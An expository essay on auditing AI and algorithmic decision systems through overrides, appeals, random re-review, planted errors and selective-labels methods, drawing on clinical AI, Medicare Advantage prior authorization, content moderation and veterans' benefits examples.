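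In *Leveraging ChatGPT for thematic analysis of medical best practice advisory data*, Jeong, Smith and colleagues (2025) used 778 comments that Stanford Hospital staff had entered in response to a model predicting which patients would deteriorate. ChatGPT sorted the usable comments into themes, which included errors and corrections to data, and its labels matched a human coder's for about 82% of them. A language model could therefore help a hospital read more comments than its staff have time for, but the researchers did not test whether the comments revealed real faults.

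*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes how feedback led to repairs in Hyperscribe, which uses language models to turn a recorded consultation into entries in the patient's chart. One clinician complained that it had recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own. The developers found that their instructions for telling speakers apart were vague, so they rewrote them and changed the speech-recognition supplier. The study covered 107 pieces of feedback over three months, during which the share that reported errors fell from 79% to 30%.

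That share is not an error rate, because clinicians may have grown tired of reporting errors. Several of the researchers also work for the company that makes Hyperscribe. The company's tests on 823 cases are less encouraging. The first four versions, which included changes to instructions and safeguards, all had median scores of about 84%. The median rose to 95% with newer underlying models. Still, a repair that stops the system from confusing speakers could matter a great deal to a few patients without changing the median.

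Clinicians spent 919 hours preparing the scoring criteria, and testing each version then cost about $3,600. An institution with a similar test set can add every upheld dispute to it. If a later version repeats the error, the developers will find out before it affects a patient.

### The risks of retraining on overrides

Staff sometimes override correct recommendations and accept incorrect ones. Retraining a model as if every override were a correction and every accepted recommendation were correct would therefore include those mistakes in the training data.

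*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in Kenya in which experts reviewed 1,000 urgent warnings from a language model. They rated 918 of the warnings definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but thought only 284 of the clinicians' decisions were justified. Clinicians departed fully or partly from the advice in 805 cases. Even if all 284 justified decisions were among these, the other 521 departures were unjustified, and a model retrained on all 805 would learn the clinicians' mistakes.

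Accepted recommendations can be wrong too. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations at Kenyan clinics and found harmful recommendations in 115. Of these recommendations, 67 appeared in the final notes, so a model trained on the notes would learn them as correct. A lack of feedback is even harder to interpret. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) reports that users rated only 14.9% of one installation's AI reports over 13 weeks. An institution should treat unrated reports as unchecked.

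Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, distinguish five reasons for an override, and only one calls for changing how the model ranks treatments:

| Why the clinician overrode | What to change |
|---|---|
| She knew something about the patient that the model did not | The information the model receives |
| She had the same information and disagreed | How the model ranks treatments |
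| She agreed but had no time or staff to act | Nothing in the model |
| A local protocol required something else | The system's record of local protocols |
| She lacked the skill or confidence to carry it out | The support she gets |

Suppose 35 of 50 primary care clinicians override a sound recommendation for a heart failure drug because they are unsure how to start patients on it. A model retrained on those overrides would stop recommending the drug. Singh and colleagues call this "suppression bias" and propose estimating each clinician's capability so that the model learns less from people who are unsure. They work for a company developing this approach and have not yet published results. Their method could discount a correct override by an inexperienced nurse. Asking her for her reason would be simpler.

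Using patients' outcomes instead creates another problem, because the model influences those outcomes. If it correctly predicts that a patient will deteriorate and staff prevent it, the data will show a patient who was flagged and stayed well. The retrained model may then learn that similar patients are safe. Liley, Emerson and colleagues analyse this effect in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2021). In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), Adam, Chang and colleagues warn that updates can amplify a model's own errors. Colacci, in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (2025), suggests leaving out outcomes that the model may have affected, but that could remove many of the sickest patients, whose data the model needs most.

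Retraining also can't repair a fault outside the model, such as the database queries that produced wrong scores in Allegheny County. And a successful update can cause new mistakes if staff don't know what has changed, a problem that *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) calls "update opacity". If nobody tells a nurse that the hospital has fixed an alert she had learned to override for dialysis patients, she may keep overriding it.

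## Measuring whether a dispute procedure catches errors

An institution can correct only the errors it knows about, so it also needs to know how many wrong recommendations nobody disputes. It usually has an override rate (the share of recommendations that staff set aside) and an overturn rate (the share of reviewed disputes that end in a reversal), but neither measures how many errors go undisputed.

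Spanish police accept about 95% of risk scores. A low override rate like this could mean that the system is usually right or that staff defer to it too much. A high overturn rate is just as ambiguous, because the model may often be wrong or people may object only when they are almost sure to win.

Of the hypothetical 1,000 recommendations, 100 are wrong. Staff dispute 30 of the errors, and reviewers reverse 21 of those. Staff also dispute 45 of the 900 correct recommendations, and reviewers wrongly reverse nine.

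| | Not disputed | Disputed but kept | Disputed and reversed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 70 | 9 | 21 | 100 |
| Correct recommendations | 855 | 36 | 9 | 900 |
| All recommendations | 925 | 45 | 30 | 1,000 |

The institution knows only the figures in the bottom row. Its reviewers reversed 30 of 75 disputed recommendations, and this 40% overturn rate suggests that they take objections seriously. But 79 of the 100 errors remain uncorrected, and the reviewers wrongly reversed nine correct recommendations, so 88 decisions are wrong.

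The bottom row would be the same if only 24 recommendations had been wrong, staff had disputed 22 of them and reviewers had reversed 21. Three errors would then remain uncorrected instead of 79.

### When few people appeal

US health insurance offers a rare chance to compare appeals with a random check of similar decisions. Private insurers run Medicare Advantage plans, an alternative to the government's own health insurance for older people, and often require approval before treatment. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), patients and providers appealed 11.5% of refusals in 2024, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the refusals they reconsidered.

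An earlier audit by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), estimated that 13% of refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That is a much lower share than the four in five wrong refusals that the 80.7% alone might suggest. The audit used a random sample of 250 refusals from one week in June 2019, whether or not anyone had appealed them.

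| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Appeals that succeeded, 2014–16 | About 75% |
| Refusals that insurers reversed on appeal, as a share of all refusals, 2018 | About 6% |
| Refused requests that met the coverage rules, June 2019 | 13% |

The comparison is rough because the figures come from different years and the 75% includes refusals to pay for care patients had already received. Still, the success rate of appeals greatly overstated how often insurers were wrong, and the number of successful appeals understated it.

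The range of possible error rates can be very wide. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) reports that patients and providers appealed 18% of refusals for admissions to skilled nursing facilities, and that insurers reversed 95% of the refusals appealed. If every reversal corrected an error and every refusal upheld on appeal was right, between 17% and 99% of all refusals were wrong, depending on how many of the unappealed refusals were wrong.

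Even the 17% may be too high. KFF suggests that insurers may reverse refusals on appeal to avoid an independent review, since losing there would hurt a plan's public quality rating. An insurer may also reverse a refusal because the doctor has since sent a missing document, in which case the original refusal may have been reasonable.

Institutions should publish the number of appeals as well as the share that succeed. US insurers had to publish new figures for 2025, and large Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67% of the refusals that people appealed. But KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) points out that insurers did not have to publish the number of appeals. An insurer that reports that 0% of appeals succeeded may have rejected every appeal or received none.

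### A minimum number of errors

A count of reversals can't show how many errors there were, but it can establish a minimum. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, apply this idea to posts that a platform removes automatically:

**F ≥ (1 − ε)R**

F is the number of wrongful removals, judged by the platform's own rules. R is the number of removals that the platform reversed on appeal, and ε is the share of those reversals that did not correct an error. If a platform reverses 1,000 removals and 10% of those reversals were mistakes or gestures of goodwill, it must have made at least 900 wrongful removals.

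Each genuine reversal corrects one wrongful removal, regardless of who appealed, so the number of genuine reversals is a minimum for the number of wrongful removals. The true total could be far higher, because users may not appeal every wrongful removal. Estimating that total from appeals would be much harder, because the removals that users appealed would have to resemble the rest.

In Agarwal and colleagues' illustration, a platform makes one million removals and has set a target of no more than 3% wrong, which allows 30,000 errors. It reverses 47,000 removals, or 4.7%. The platform has missed its target unless the share of reversals that were not genuine is at least

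**1 − 30,000 / 47,000 = 36.2%**

The platform doesn't have to wait for every appeal. If all the reversals are genuine, it will have found 30,000 errors after about 64% of them.

The calculation depends on several conditions, which an outsider could check from the platform's records:

| Condition | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Every reversal belongs to the group of removals being measured | The platform counts this month's reversals, including those of last month's removals |
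| The platform counts each removal once | Duplicate records inflate the number of reversals |
| The reviewer uses the same evidence, rules and standard | The user supplies new evidence, or the reviewer restores posts whenever in doubt |
| The platform sets its target in advance and independently of appeals | It defines accuracy as the share of removals that nobody overturned |

If the check suggests a missed target, Agarwal and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the reversals and removals come from different groups. They point out that the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report accuracy but not to declare a target in advance, so outsiders may have nothing to compare the reversals with.

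All three researchers work at Meta. Their paper is purely theoretical, with no tests on data, so it is unclear how often real platforms have enough reversals for the minimum to exceed a target.

In the example of 1,000 recommendations, reviewers reversed 30, nine of them mistakenly, so the model made at least 21 errors. The true number is 100. An institution with a limit of 20 errors would know that the model had exceeded it, but one with a limit of 50 would not, even though the model had made twice that many.

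Finding nothing wrong is no evidence of quality. If users can appeal only 2% of removals, for example, a check that counts reversals can never show that more than 3% of removals were wrong. A platform could also avoid an unwelcome result by granting fewer appeals, which would leave more errors uncorrected.

Staff disputes are also hard to count, because a nurse's objection often rests on a fact missing from the model's inputs. A hospital could exclude reversals based on such facts and measure only whether the model handled its inputs correctly, or include them and measure whether the recommendation suited the patient. Both measures are useful, but the hospital has to use the same definition of error for its error limit as for its count.

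A similar calculation works for cases that a system missed. Suppose a platform removes one million posts and later confirms, after users' reports, that it had wrongly left up another 140,000. It caught at most 1,000,000 of 1,140,000 harmful posts, or 87.7%, even if every removal was right. The million must include every harmful post the platform removed, by whatever route, or the result will be too low. A hospital could make the same calculation with patients who turned out to have sepsis but never triggered an alert.

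### Checking cases that nobody disputed

To look for the 70 errors that nobody disputed, the institution can draw a random sample of the 925 undisputed cases and give each one to a reviewer who doesn't know what the model recommended or what staff decided. A sample of 100 will contain seven or eight errors on average.

One such sample gives only a rough estimate. It will usually contain between 3 and 12 errors, so the institution would estimate between about 28 and 111 undisputed errors. With a sample of 400, the estimate would usually fall between about 50 and 90.

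Reviewers' mistakes can matter as much as the sample size. If reviewers find all seven or eight real errors in the sample of 100 but also wrongly fault 5% of the correct decisions, they will report about 12 errors. The institution can reduce this overcount by having another reviewer assess each apparent error without knowing why it was selected.

The institution can also mix in disputed cases without telling the reviewers which they are. Agarwal and colleagues recommend rechecking a sample of successful appeals this way to measure ε. In the example, this would show that about nine of the 30 reversals were mistakes. With samples of undisputed cases, rejected disputes and reversals, the institution could estimate every number in the table.

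A purely random sample may include very few of the patients a hospital worries about most. Ho, Marcus and Ray (2021), in *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, describe stratified sampling, which samples chosen types of cases at higher rates. If a hospital checks half of its dialysis patients and a tenth of the others, each dialysis case checked should count as two patients in the overall estimate, and each other case checked as ten. They warn that staff may take more care with the cases they expect reviewers to check and less with the rest.

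They also warn against relying on appeals to find errors, partly because many people with good cases lack the money or help to appeal. In research they cite, errors were about as common in decisions that nobody appealed as in all decisions.

Blind re-review can still miss errors that the reviewers share with the staff and the model. An outside specialist is more likely to notice those errors.

### Quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

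An institution can check cases at random for years without improving its decisions. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals decides veterans' disputes over disability compensation and other benefits. Between 2003 and 2016, a team of attorneys reviewed a random 5–10% of its judges' draft decisions. If the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it.

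Random selection made this a natural experiment. The reviewed and unreviewed cases should have been otherwise alike, so any later difference in outcomes would probably be due to the review. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) compared nearly 600,000 cases and found that review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often a court sent a case back to the Board.

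The researchers compared reviewed cases directly with unreviewed ones, so the small share of cases reviewed can't explain this result. They argue from internal records that the programme was ineffective "likely by design". The team was supposed to both correct errors and produce the Board's accuracy figure, but every error it recorded lowered that figure.

The Board reported accuracy of between 91% and 95% for over a decade, according to SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, a Stanford University article about the study. Yet when veterans appealed decisions the team had judged free of error, the court sent back nearly three-quarters of them. Veterans probably appealed the weaker decisions, so this doesn't mean three-quarters of all approved decisions were faulty. The lack of any difference between reviewed and unreviewed cases is better evidence that the review didn't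 work.

*VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023), testimony on a later audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, suggests how the accuracy figure could be so high. The Board's reviewers counted only errors they considered "undebatable", and most of the review attorneys and their chief had to agree on each one. In the 2022 financial year they found errors in 144 of 1,779 sampled drafts under the Board's new appeals system, an accuracy rate of 91.9%. The court sent back all or part of more than 80% of the decisions that veterans appealed between 2019 and 2022.

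The Board and the court differed mainly in what they counted as an error. About three-quarters of the court's reasons for sending cases back concerned inadequate explanations, and some of the decisions sent back for those reasons may have reached the right result. A larger sample would not have helped much, because the Board's yearly figure already had a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points.

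Judges were also free to ignore the reviewers' advice, and Curda found that the Board did not track whether they corrected the errors. According to GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), a web page with later updates, judges now have ten days to state whether they will make a correction, and the Board reports high compliance. But a judge's promise to correct a draft doesn't show that fewer cases will come back from the court. The Board has also renamed the accuracy rate the "quality assurance rate".

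An institution could use random selection to test its dispute procedure. Suppose a hospital can send only half of its disputes to a second physician. If it chooses that half at random, it can later compare how patients in the two groups fared, or have blinded specialists judge both sets of decisions. The evaluators should not belong to a department whose budget or reputation depends on the result.

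### Planting wrong recommendations

Re-review can show how many errors remain uncorrected, but not whether staff missed them or noticed and kept quiet. Planted errors can help distinguish the two. The institution mixes recommendations it knows to be wrong with ordinary ones and tracks what happens to each.

With the same probabilities as in the example, staff would notice 30 of 50 planted errors and dispute 15, and reviewers would reverse ten or 11. The records would show the disputes and reversals but not the errors that staff noticed and let pass. To count those, the institution could have staff write down their own judgement before they see the recommendation, or ask them soon afterwards whether they thought it was wrong. Fifty planted errors give only a rough result, because if the true share caught is 21%, the measured share could easily be anywhere from 10% to 32%.

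The trials in which researchers planted errors in ChatGPT's advice measured how well physicians diagnosed the cases, not how objections would have been handled. An institution that plants errors to test its dispute procedure also has to have staff use the usual form under the usual time pressure, and the reviewer must not know which disputes concern planted errors. It should include correct recommendations too, because otherwise staff could get a perfect score by disputing everything.

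A hospital can test whether nurses catch a wrong dose by planting one in a completed case or a simulation. It should not plant one in a live patient's record, where a missed error could harm the patient. Staff may be more careful in an exercise than on an ordinary shift, so the test may overstate how many errors they normally catch. Errors the model has actually made are better test material than invented ones, which may be too obvious.

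An institution can test its measurements in the same way. Agarwal and colleagues propose adding duplicate appeals, mismatched records and biased audit results to a simulation to see whether their checks detect these problems. Such a test could reveal, for example, that a hospital's software counts one dispute twice when two nurses sign the form.

### When the outcome is known for only one decision

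Later events can sometimes settle who was right. Warren and colleagues, for example, had records of later diagnoses, so they could count the cancers that both mammogram readers had missed. But often an institution learns the outcome only if it makes a particular decision, which researchers call the selective labels problem. As *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) explains, a bank finds out whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan, and an employer sees how well a candidate works only if it hires her.

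The problem also affects bail and child welfare. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) notes that a court can see whether a defendant fails to appear or is rearrested only if it releases the defendant. A child welfare agency may likewise learn whether a child needed foster care only if it investigates the report.

Suppose a model recommends refusing 500 loans. Officers override 100 of the refusals, and 80 of those applicants repay. Nobody knows how many of the other 400 would have repaid, so the number of good applicants among the 500 could be anywhere from 80 to 480. The officers presumably chose the applicants who looked most reliable, so applying the 80% repayment rate to the other 400 would probably overstate the model's errors.

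The bank could try to fill the gap by comparing refused applicants with similar ones who received loans. This works only if the record contains everything relevant that influenced the officers, and if some applicants of each kind received loans. An officer who met the applicant may have noticed something that nobody wrote down. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) covers cases with this kind of hidden information, where it can generally establish only a range of possible results rather than one figure.

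*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections often fail even without hidden information. It proposes using experts' consistent decisions to help fill in missing outcomes when training a model. This would be a poor way to look for undisputed errors, because it would treat a mistake that all the experts make as a correct decision.

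A bank can get better evidence by lending to a few randomly chosen applicants it would otherwise refuse. If it made small loans to 40 of 400 such applicants and 20 repaid, it could estimate that about half of the 400 would have repaid, though the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds. A hospital could offer a harmless follow-up test to a random sample of patients for whom the system raised no alert.

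A court or hospital can have an expert review a case without knowing the original decision. The expert can say whether she would have decided differently, but not what would have happened if the court or hospital had. They can't test that directly, because a court would have to release dangerous defendants at random and a hospital would have to withhold sepsis treatment to see whether an alert was right.
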